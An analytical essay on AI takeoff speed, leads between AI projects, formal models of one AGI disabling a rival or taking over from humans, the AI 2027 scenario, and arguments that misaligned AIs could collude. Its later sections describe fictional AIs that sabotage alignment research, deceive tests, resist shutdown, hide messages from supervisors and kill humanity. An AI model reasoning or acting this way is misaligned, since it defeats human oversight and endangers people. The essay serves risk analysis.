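The philosopher Toby Ord starts from a simpler equation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the growth of an AI's capability A as

dA/dt = kA^r

where k is a constant. Ord's *r* is 1 + λ − β rather than λ/β, but both are greater than 1 in exactly the same cases. When *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, so it doubles in equal periods of time. When *r* is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the curve becomes vertical at a finite date. For example, if *r* is 2, capability starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, then capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 10 shortly before the eleventh month ends. At twelve months it is infinite.

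Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do this. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the time needed to build a successor the "generation time".

Suppose that each cycle takes three months and adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. This is faster than exponential growth, but the curve never becomes vertical, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, however large.

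A vertical curve would require the cycles to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stayed finite. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined this in 1985. If AI researchers ran on chips that they kept making faster, the first doubling of chip speed might take two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years.

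Real cycles of AI self-improvement probably have a minimum length. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. Ord thinks the quick cycles would soon run out of improvements unless the slow ones kept going too. Growth could plausibly speed up while AI takes over the research and the cycles get shorter, then settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off near some limit.

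This rules out the most extreme version of an explosion, but not a very fast one. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. It would also widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind.

### What a three-month lead becomes

Imagine two AI projects, one of which always reaches each milestone three months after the other. At today's pace, the leader is three months of progress ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast and stays there for three months, the gap is

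3 months × 10 = 30 months of progress at today's pace

The follower is still three months behind on the calendar, but that lag now equals two and a half years of progress, even though the follower has not slowed down or made any mistake.

To convert this into software efficiency, we again assume that software quality doubles every 4.5 months at today's pace. The table shows the leader's advantage after progress has run at each speed for the whole lag.

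| Lag | Today's pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 4.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | about 100 times |
| 6 months | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | about 10,000 times |

A follower could offset a leader's 1.6-fold advantage in efficiency by buying more chips, but could hardly offset a 100-fold one. A 100-fold gain might be equivalent to the lead in computing power that Takahashi thought a dominant system would need.

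Even in a fast intelligence explosion, one project can pull away from the others only if its capability doubles in much less time than the lag between them. At ten times today's pace, the leader's capability would double about every two weeks, which gives six or seven doublings over a three-month lag but only two over a one-month lag. The leader's advantage also stops growing once the pace is steady. If both projects reach the same ceiling, a follower with a three-month lag gets there three months after the leader, so much depends on whether the leader can disable its rival in that time. Other projects might also join forces against the leader.

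There are good reasons to doubt that capability will double so quickly. In early accounts of an intelligence explosion, AI thinks at the speed of a computer's processor, which performs billions of steps a second. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and the larger ones are slower. If training a successor takes three to six months, a project with a three-month lead may complete at most one training cycle before the follower reaches the point where the leader started. New chips, data centres and power supplies also take months or years to build, however good their designs are.

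The returns may also be poor. Each equal reduction in a model's errors has required multiplying its training resources by a large factor. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the number of people working on them has grown quickly. But that steady rate does not show that *r* is below 1, because automated research would supply its own growing workforce. Whether *r* is above 1 depends on whether software has improved faster than the research effort has grown, and the estimates of *r* weakly suggest that it has.

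Future AIs might also learn new skills while they work, as people do, and so improve without the long wait to train a successor from scratch. People who try to improve their own thinking tend to stop making gains fairly soon, but an AI may be able to change more about itself.

The lags are currently short. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; "RSI" means recursive self-improvement) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's warning that companies have stronger models internally than the ones they release. Outsiders who compare public models may therefore misjudge the gap between projects.

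### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

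The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested the index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

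METR guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. The feedback loop therefore seems to have begun, although Chan and colleagues thought in September that it was not yet strong enough to sustain an explosion. If software quality now doubles in a little over two months, a three-month lead amounts to between one and two doublings, well short of what a leader would need to pull away.

The trend is more worrying than the current level. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Some people who follow this closely had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

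We can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Mowshowitz notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, but such secrecy also helps a leader stay ahead.

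In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that during METR's review, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

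METR assessed only Anthropic, so its findings do not show whether the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. If all the companies have doubled their pace, a three-month lead now equals six months of progress at the old rate. If only Anthropic has, its rivals' lag is getting longer, and the table above understates the gap.

### What has to wait for experiments

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, doubts that more intelligence can speed up progress as much as people assume. Luuk argues that a more intelligent scientist chooses better hypotheses to test, but each test still takes just as long.

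In Luuk's model, a researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability b and otherwise picks one at random. A random pick turns out to be useful with probability p. If one researcher has skill b₁ and another has skill b₂, the first finds useful hypotheses faster by a factor of

(b₁ + (1 − b₁)p) / (b₂ + (1 − b₂)p)

If b₁ is 0.9, b₂ is 0.1 and one random pick in ten is useful, the more intelligent researcher is 4.8 times as fast as the other. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but can't exceed b₁/b₂, which is 9. In Luuk's simulations, the advantage for this pair ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even a researcher who always chose useful hypotheses needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when tests were a hundred times as fast.

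The limit of nine depends on the assumption that the weaker researcher already picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. In other simulations, where the weaker researcher was much closer to guessing at random, the stronger researcher's advantage was more than 80-fold. The model also fixes how long each test takes. A real superintelligence might design quicker tests, run thousands at once, or learn more from old results.

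Luuk accepts that the argument is weaker for purely digital work, which includes a lot of AI research, so it does not rule out a rapid lead in software. The argument is stronger against the idea that a leader could quickly turn that lead into new weapons or factories, which it would have to test in the physical world. A project might be 30 months ahead in software but have only three months to build anything with that lead.

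### A lead that grows through the economy

Given more time, a leader could pull away without an intelligence explosion. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models the leader and follower as whole economies, such as rival blocs of countries. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead keeps widening by itself until the follower can no longer realistically restore the balance in time.

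In the model, AGI can replace human workers completely. The gap in income per person between the two economies is

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

where each Δ is the difference between the leader and the follower in the logarithm of a quantity. The quantities are capital per person (κ), the quality of technology (x) and the extent to which businesses have put AI to work (z), while α is capital's share of income.

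Suppose that capital takes a third of income, and that the leader is twice as advanced as the follower in both technology and its use of AI. If both economies have the same capital per person, the leader's income is about 2.5 times the follower's. If investors quickly move their money to where it earns more, the leader also gets more capital, and its income rises to four times the follower's.

Sytsma finds several ways for such a gap to keep growing. Better AI can speed up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion. Businesses that use more AI also generate more experience for it to learn from, which improves the AI and encourages them to use more. And a richer economy can buy more chips and data centres, which let it run more AI and become richer still. In simulations with a wide range of assumptions, some early leads faded as the follower copied the technology and invested, while others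 grew enormously. Sytsma classes a gap as most severe when the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's.

This makes Hanson's side of the 2008 debate harder to defend. He expected technology to spread from one inventor to another, and in many of the simulations it spreads fast enough to keep the follower competitive. But slow, ordinary economic growth can also produce a permanent leader.

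We can't estimate how likely that is from the simulations, because the ranges of assumptions are very wide. The simulations also leave out loss of control and assume that AGI works reliably, but a misaligned system could disrupt the leader's plans as easily as the follower's.

A follower does much better by intervening while the gap is still small than by making a larger effort later. It can often delay or prevent a lead that comes from investment and the wider use of AI, but it can usually do little once an intelligence explosion has opened up a large gap.

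## A model of whether the first superintelligence can disable the second

A three-month lead does little for an AI project unless it can use those months to stop the project behind it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a small model of this idea, in which the outcome depends on whether the first system can finish an attack before the second finishes its defences. They use "AGI" for a system that plans strategically and seeks power, and they assume any such system that survives will eventually become superintelligent.

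### Four lengths of time

The lag-attack-defence model has four quantities:

- **Takeoff time** runs from the moment an AGI comes into existence until it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag** is the time between the start of the first AGI's takeoff and the start of the second's.
- **Attack time** is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and carry out an attack.
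- **Defence time** is how long an AGI needs, after takeoff, to plan and put in place a defence.

An attack here means anything that permanently disempowers a rival whose defence is not ready. Once the defence is ready, every attack fails.

Suppose we start a clock when the first AGI's takeoff begins. The first AGI can complete an attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second AGI starts later, so its defence is ready only after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. The first AGI therefore wins if

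takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that takeoff takes equally long for both systems, so it cancels out:

attack time < lag + defence time

If this holds, one system ends up in control. Otherwise both survive.

The inequality favours the leader. If an attack takes 100 days and the lag is 90 days, the follower has only 10 days to build a defence. If the lag is longer than the attack time, even an instant defence comes too late. If an attack takes less time than building a defence, the leader wins however short the lag is.

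Takeoff time drops out of the model, even though much of the debate about AI takeover concerns how fast takeoff will be. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an example in which the speed matters. Two projects are six months apart, and each needs nine months to get from human level to a point where progress becomes much faster, then three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the fast stage, and Bostrom thought this would give it a decisive strategic advantage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein get a different answer because in their model only the order of events matters, however much more capable the attacker is.

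They also suggest ways to let capability count. In one, the leader's chance of winning is

C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m)

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict, and m measures how much an advantage in computing power helps. We can treat more efficient software as extra computing power and set m to 1. At today's pace of progress, a three-month lead makes the leader's software about 1.6 times as efficient as the follower's, which gives it a 62% chance of winning. If progress were ten times as fast, the advantage would be about 100-fold and the chance 99%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the course of the takeoff would matter in a model like this.

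Speed matters indirectly even in the simple version. In one of their examples, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and the lag is 51, so the follower would be ready at 101, just too late to stop the leader. If both systems had fewer resources and took 50% longer over everything, attack time would be 150 and defence time 75. With the lag still at 51, the follower would be ready at 126, in time to survive. An intelligence explosion would instead help the leader, because it would make attack and defence faster without shortening the lag.

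### From times to probabilities

Nobody knows how long any of these things will take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two ways of working with guesses. The simpler one asks only which of the three times will be longest, which second and which shortest. They imagine someone who expects the lag to last months and attack and defence to take days, with defence taking about half as long as attack. That person might choose these probabilities:

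| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The leader's chance of winning is at least 0.92, the total probability of the four cases in which it is certain to win. It can also win when the attack time is the longest of the three. For example, an attack that takes 10 days still beats a lag of 7 days followed by a defence of 5. Almost all of the 0.92 comes from the two rows with the longest lag, so the figure doesn't suit a reader who expects a short lag.

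The other method gives each time an average and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the guess is, and treats each as normally distributed (a bell curve). The leader wins if its margin is above zero, where

margin = lag + defence time − attack time

If the three times are independent, we find the average margin by adding and subtracting the averages. We find its standard deviation by adding the squares of the three standard deviations and taking the square root.

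In the first example, the lag averages 60 with a standard deviation of 3. Attack time averages 6 and defence time averages 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is 60 + 3 − 6 = 57, and its standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3. Zero is about 17 standard deviations below the average, so the leader is practically certain to win.

In the second case, the lag averages 15 and the attack time averages 30, both with standard deviations of 3. Defence time is unchanged. The average margin is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12, and its standard deviation is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 0.3% of the time. This agrees with the 0.003 that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein report.

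The leader's chance of winning is only 0.3% if we are very sure of the lag and the attack time. If we keep the same averages but raise the standard deviation of the lag to 6 and that of the attack time to 12, the chance rises to about 19%. Even those standard deviations seem too small for something nobody has ever seen.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attacking will be quicker than defending, mainly because of research on cybersecurity. They also tentatively think that the lag will probably be longer than the attack time. Either condition would be enough for the leader to win.

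### When the leader can choose not to attack

So far the leader attacks automatically. In a more realistic version it weighs its options, and attacks if

p × (value of winning) + (1 − p) × (value of failing) > value of not attacking

where p is the chance it gives itself of succeeding. Suppose the leader values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 20, and a failed attack at 10. It will then attack if it thinks it has more than an 11% chance. If a failed attack would bring ruinous retaliation, worth −100, it needs a chance above 60%.

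Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first case to be more typical. A leader that wins permanently removes the threat from its rival, whereas one that holds back may be overtaken and attacked. The follower should defend itself whenever it has any chance of being ready in time, because being destroyed is much worse than wasting some effort. So letting the leader choose whether to attack and the follower choose whether to defend changes little unless a failed attack would leave the leader much worse off. It might if the systems gained a lot from trading with each other, or if failure led to a long war.

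People could also try to make victory less valuable to an AI. An AI that cares much less about next year than about today would gain little from having the world to itself later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think changing what the systems want and believe in these ways may be more feasible than changing the lag or the attack and defence times.

They also consider a follower that attacks instead of defending. It succeeds against a leader that is building a defence only if

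lag + attack time < defence time

This condition is hard to meet, and the leader may well strike while the follower is still preparing. The leader has little reason to defend itself instead of attacking, since a failed attack leaves it about as well off as a successful defence would. Both sides will therefore probably behave as before.

### Doubt about who is ahead, and more than two systems

Uncertainty about who is ahead makes a bigger difference. Suppose an AGI is sure that it and its rival are six months apart, but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. Suppose also that attack takes four months and defence two. If the AGI is ahead, its attack will succeed, because 4 is less than 6 + 2. If it is behind, its attack will come far too late, and its rival may already have attacked it. This uncertainty makes attacking less attractive and defending more so, which is why Kirk-Giannini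 and Goldstein suggest keeping AGIs uncertain about one another's abilities.

This reverses the usual advice in political science, where better information about each side's strength helps prevent wars by making bargains easier. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the systems can't bargain. They rely on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that even rational opponents may fight if they have reason to lie about their strength or can't trust each other to keep an agreement. If the follower gave up some of its resources in exchange for peace, the leader could take them and attack anyway. But if the two had enough to gain from trade, the leader might keep its word, and both would survive.

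Extra rivals also help, because an attacker that wants sole control has to beat all of them. It must divide its resources among them, and any of them might attack it first. If it had a 92% chance against each rival and the results were independent, its chance of beating five would be 0.92⁵, or about 66%, and its chance of beating ten would be about 43%. The results would not be independent if the rivals shared a weakness, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want AGIs to be as varied as possible.

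They see drawbacks to both remedies. More AI projects would shorten the lag, but would make it harder for humanity to agree never to build power-seeking AGI, or to catch one before it escapes. More varied systems would make it less likely that one method will align them all.

### How long the lags are now

The leading companies were very close together in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In May, Epoch AI had found that a gap of 8 points corresponded to about four months. At that rate, Google was about 45 days behind, or less if progress has since become faster.

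Which model leads also depends on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra first took the top place, it was ahead in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. If AGIs were this evenly matched, each might have trouble telling whether it was the leader.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

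Raschka also gives a figure of 93 days for Kimi on 3 December. This counts the days since the closed model that Kimi matched came out, so it rises every day until a better open-weight model appears, and it does not mean that Moonshot had slipped back by a month. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot was selling access to the model by 23 October, only 52 days after the closed model came out.

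The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't tune their models to. In cybersecurity, which is closest to what the lag-attack-defence model describes, Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was six to seven months behind. In July the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the lag of an earlier version at four to seven months.

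To see what these lags would mean in the model, suppose that an attack takes 90 days.

| Follower | Lag | Time left to build a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | About 45 days | About 45 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November | 64 days | 26 days |
| Amazon Ergo, December | 175 days | None |
| GLM-5.3, cybersecurity, October | 6–7 months | None |

If an attack took a week, none of these followers would have any time. If it required new weapons or factories, it might take a year, and all of them would have months. So today's short lags are reassuring only if attacks are slow, and nobody has measured how long an attack would take.

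These lags are also between products on sale, not between AGIs trying to disable each other. A sudden jump in ability at one company could make the lag much longer. But an open-weight model would be unusually hard to disable, because copies would be on computers all over the world.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Private models can make the true lag longer or shorter than the public one. If a leader and a follower both keep new models private for some time before releasing them, then

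true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader and the follower wait equally long before releasing their models, the public lag equals the true lag. But if the public lag is 45 days and the leader keeps its models private for four months while the follower does so for one, the true lag is about four and a half months.

Delays like this do occur. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, but gave it only to trusted defenders, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before the public. In November a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008, according to Linford (2026) in *Quantum proof marks a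 threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.

A company or an AI that planned to disable its rivals would have a strong reason to hide its best model, so the public figures are least reliable in the situation where the lag would matter most.

### Motives and people

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein include a motive for attacking in their definition of AGI, so their results apply to systems that want power and would be better off without rivals. We can infer little from these results about an AI that does the work it is given and has no further ambitions, or about a company that has a long lead and just sells its product.

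The inequality also doesn't depend on whether the leader is aligned. An obedient system ordered by its government to disable foreign rivals would have to do so before they could defend themselves, just as a misaligned system acting for itself would. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the separate judgement that many systems would be safer, even if only a tenth of them are aligned. They also mention that alignment could affect the timing, since an aligned follower may need longer to defend itself against a misaligned leader if making it safe also makes it a little less capable.

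People have almost no part in the model. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein set aside the possibility that humanity decides not to build such systems, or learns to detect and disable them. They do suggest that engineers could give the follower a head start by finding and repairing weaknesses in its software. But in the inequality, this can at most reduce defence time to zero, which doesn't protect the follower if the lag is longer than the attack time.

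In reality, people could finish many defences before the second AGI exists. Anthropic tried to make this possible by restricting the release of Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable one. The head start lasted about five months, until GLM-5.3 arrived.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't think their model fits a conflict between an AGI and humanity, because people have no takeoff and no lag, and because such a conflict would probably look more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models that case separately. An AGI earns a reward r at every step, and there is a probability p at each step that people will shut it down for good. It values a reward one step away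 at only γ times its full worth, where γ is less than 1. If it cooperates, it can expect

r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

If it takes over, it pays a cost C, misses one step's reward, and is then safe from shutdown, so it can expect

γr / (1 − γ) − C

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, cooperating is worth about 50r and taking over is worth 99r − C, so taking over is better if C is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. If the AGI is less patient, with γ at 0.9, cooperating is worth about 9.2r and taking over 9r − C, so it should leave people in charge even if C is zero.

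Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make takeover look more attractive than it is. He also finds that if the AGI has nothing to lose by taking over and both sides know it, no stable peace is possible, because people would want to shut it down first. His proofs don't cover cases with several AGIs. He says only that two misaligned AGIs might compete with each other or cooperate against people.

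## AI 2027: two superintelligences that strike a deal

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, rival AI systems can't bargain, so the leader either disables the follower in time or fails to. In both endings of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), an American and a Chinese superintelligence negotiate instead of fighting.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote this scenario with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander and published it in April 2025. They tested their ideas in about 25 tabletop exercises and wrote the story month by month. They call the slowdown ending more hopeful, but say it is not a recommendation.

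### Up to the vote

Two fictional companies, OpenBrain and DeepCent, lead American and Chinese AI respectively. Chinese hackers steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, but OpenBrain has twice as much computing power, and by August DeepCent is two months behind. In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human speed, and they make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week.

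Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. It ends up wanting to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares about people roughly as much as most people care about insects.

When researchers add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment research, which suggests that it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, but reaches opposite decisions.

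### The race ending

If the committee votes to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is therefore very well aligned to Agent-4 rather than to humans.

DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. The two want different things but agree to support each other against people. Agent-5 tells the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by giving their AI more factories and a larger part in the armed forces, so the rivalry that might have kept the AIs in check gives them power instead.

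In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It supposedly wants both nations to flourish, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. For a while people live very well, with cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. Consensus-1 waits because its chance of winning improves as it gains power. In mid-2030, when people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

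### The slowdown ending

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. Researchers question the isolated copies, which tell contradictory lies. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it has to reason in English, so it can't plot without people seeing. Researchers try different training methods, read its reasoning to see which ones work, and use what they learn to build Safer-2, which is aligned. Each model then helps to check a more capable one, up to the superintelligent Safer-4 in April 2028. OpenBrain loses its lead in the process, because Safer-1 speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The American government makes up for this by having five rival companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain.

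China can't slow down without falling further behind, so DeepCent settles for a quick alignment method that doesn't work. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer a set of tests. China runs the tests in data centres where DeepCent-2 may already control security, and DeepCent-2 passes.

In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it doesn't care about China at all, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. As the stronger party, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and freedom to act as it likes on Earth. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of the resources. Consensus-1 will enforce these terms along with a public peace treaty. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the treaty.

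People survive in this ending, and most become far better off. But Safer-4 answers to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, and the AI Futures Project thinks the committee could plausibly either give up its power or keep it indefinitely. In 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and the United States comes to control a world government.

In a comment on Veld's (2026) sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Kokotajlo later admitted that this ending is flawed because Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight. In the sequel, three American companies are within a month of one another, and Agent-4 resists. It lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies with the Chinese AI Deep-2, and then offers itself to governments that fear American dominance. A rival American company has an aligned system, Elara-3, which eventually makes a deal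 with Agent-4 and Deep-2.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | Veld's sequel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bargains | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 |
| Which are aligned with people | Neither | Safer-4, with the committee | Elara-3, with the US government |
| What they agree | A successor that serves both | Earth and most of space go to Safer-4's side | Earth and 25% of space go to Elara-3's side |
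| What happens to people | Nearly all die in 2030 | They live under American-led world government | The same, without three-quarters of space |

The Chinese government loses control in all three stories, because its own AI sells it out.

### What a deal needs

Two rivals need to gain more from a deal than from fighting. Suppose they are dividing resources worth 1 in total. The stronger side would win a war with probability p, and a war would cost the stronger side a and the weaker side b. Both then prefer peace if the stronger side's share is between

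p − a and p + b

If one side's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.7 and fighting would make each side lose 0.1 of what is at stake, both would accept any deal that gives the first side 60% to 80%. Since war always destroys something, there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's theory of why rational opponents still fight starts from this point.

The formula also shows how an aligned system can get a bad deal. In Veld's sequel, Agent-4 and Deep-2 think they have only a 10% chance of taking over, yet they get 75% of space. If Elara-3's side would win the other 90% of the time, it should accept the remaining 25% only if it thinks war would be as bad as losing at least 65% of everything at stake. Elara-3 accepts because war would kill a great many people and the people it represents don't want to risk everything. Its opponents care much less about destruction, so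 they can demand more.

Each side also has to verify that the other is keeping its word. Human governments fail at this in *AI 2027*. In December 2027 the United States and China consider spying on each other, switching off their chips under inspection, and fitting chips with tamper-resistant monitors. The AIs are confident that a fairly strict scheme could work, but neither government trusts the technology or wants to be seen giving in, so they do nothing.

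Superintelligences might be better at making treaties they can rely on. If they know how to give an AI whatever goals they choose, they can build one, such as Consensus-1, whose goal is to carry out their treaty, and both can inspect the design. Consensus-1 also solves the problem of enforcement, because the two countries replace their old chips gradually and at the same pace. According to the AI Futures Project, a side that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Neither side needs to find every hidden data centre, because the new AI will find them. Veld compares this to people accepting a government strong enough to stop their neighbours from robbing them.

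All this depends on the AIs having solved alignment for themselves. AIs at about human level could not build a Consensus-1 and would face much the same difficulties as states. Even Veld's superhuman AIs need nearly a year to make enough of the new chips. Until then, they rely on inspectors, mass surveillance and the shutdown of about 90% of the world's AI computing power.

### Why the AIs might leave people out

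*A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying*, by Thane Ruthenis, argues against the idea that we could control misaligned AGIs by having them supervise one another. Some people hope this would work because systems that don't share our goals probably don't share each other's either, so one should be willing to report another for a reward.

Ruthenis describes several ways in which superintelligences could conspire under supervision. They could hide messages in ordinary text that only another superintelligence would notice. They might not even need messages. Better reasoners should reason more alike, Ruthenis thinks, so each could work out what the others would do, much as two criminals who know each other well can give the police matching alibis without rehearsing. They could also plan to build a joint successor later, with goals such as

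U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are what the two systems want and w₁ and w₂ are their agreed weights. This is very close to Consensus-1. People have no term in the sum, because nobody has worked out how to write human values into an AI or to check that someone else has. An AI could show us how, but it would gain nothing by adding another claimant.

Ruthenis thinks the conclusion holds even without these technical devices, because powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. For example, two industrial nations that are old enemies might arrive to colonise a tribe's land. The tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is sensible, and that nation considers it. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it talks to its enemy many times, hints at the offer to win a point on something else, and ends up with a counter-offer better than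 anything the tribe could make. The two nations divide the tribe's land between them, even though neither is loyal to the other.

The argument that good reasoners will cooperate without communicating is the most speculative part, because two systems could reason equally well and both conclude they should cheat. The colonial comparison is stronger, but history is less uniform than Ruthenis suggests. Siam, for example, stayed independent between the British and French empires, although it had to give up territory to both.

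### What could prevent an alliance

The AIs might betray each other. Veld notes that the best policy for each of Agent-4 and Deep-2 would be to cooperate while that benefited it, then betray the other once it could seize power alone. They keep cooperating only because neither ever gains that ability. Ruthenis concedes that a system could try to sabotage the joint successor in its own favour, but expects superintelligences to handle this at least as well as countries handle treaties.

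AI systems could also join forces against any one of them that grew too strong. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects such coalitions to prevent a single system from dominating. This is plausible, but systems can keep each other in check and still take what they want from people. In the race ending, everyone dies even though DeepCent-2 treats Agent-5 as an equal.

People might have something to offer AIs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes letting AIs own property and make contracts, so that they would lose valuable trade by going to war with us. One of its two authors accepted in a forum discussion that trade might eventually stop benefiting both sides. This happens in the race ending, where the robot economy depends heavily on human suppliers at first and hardly at all later. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on biology and game theory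 to argue that powerful agents often settle into arrangements other than conquest or extermination. But those patterns come from groups in which each side has power over the other, and people may lose their power over AIs.

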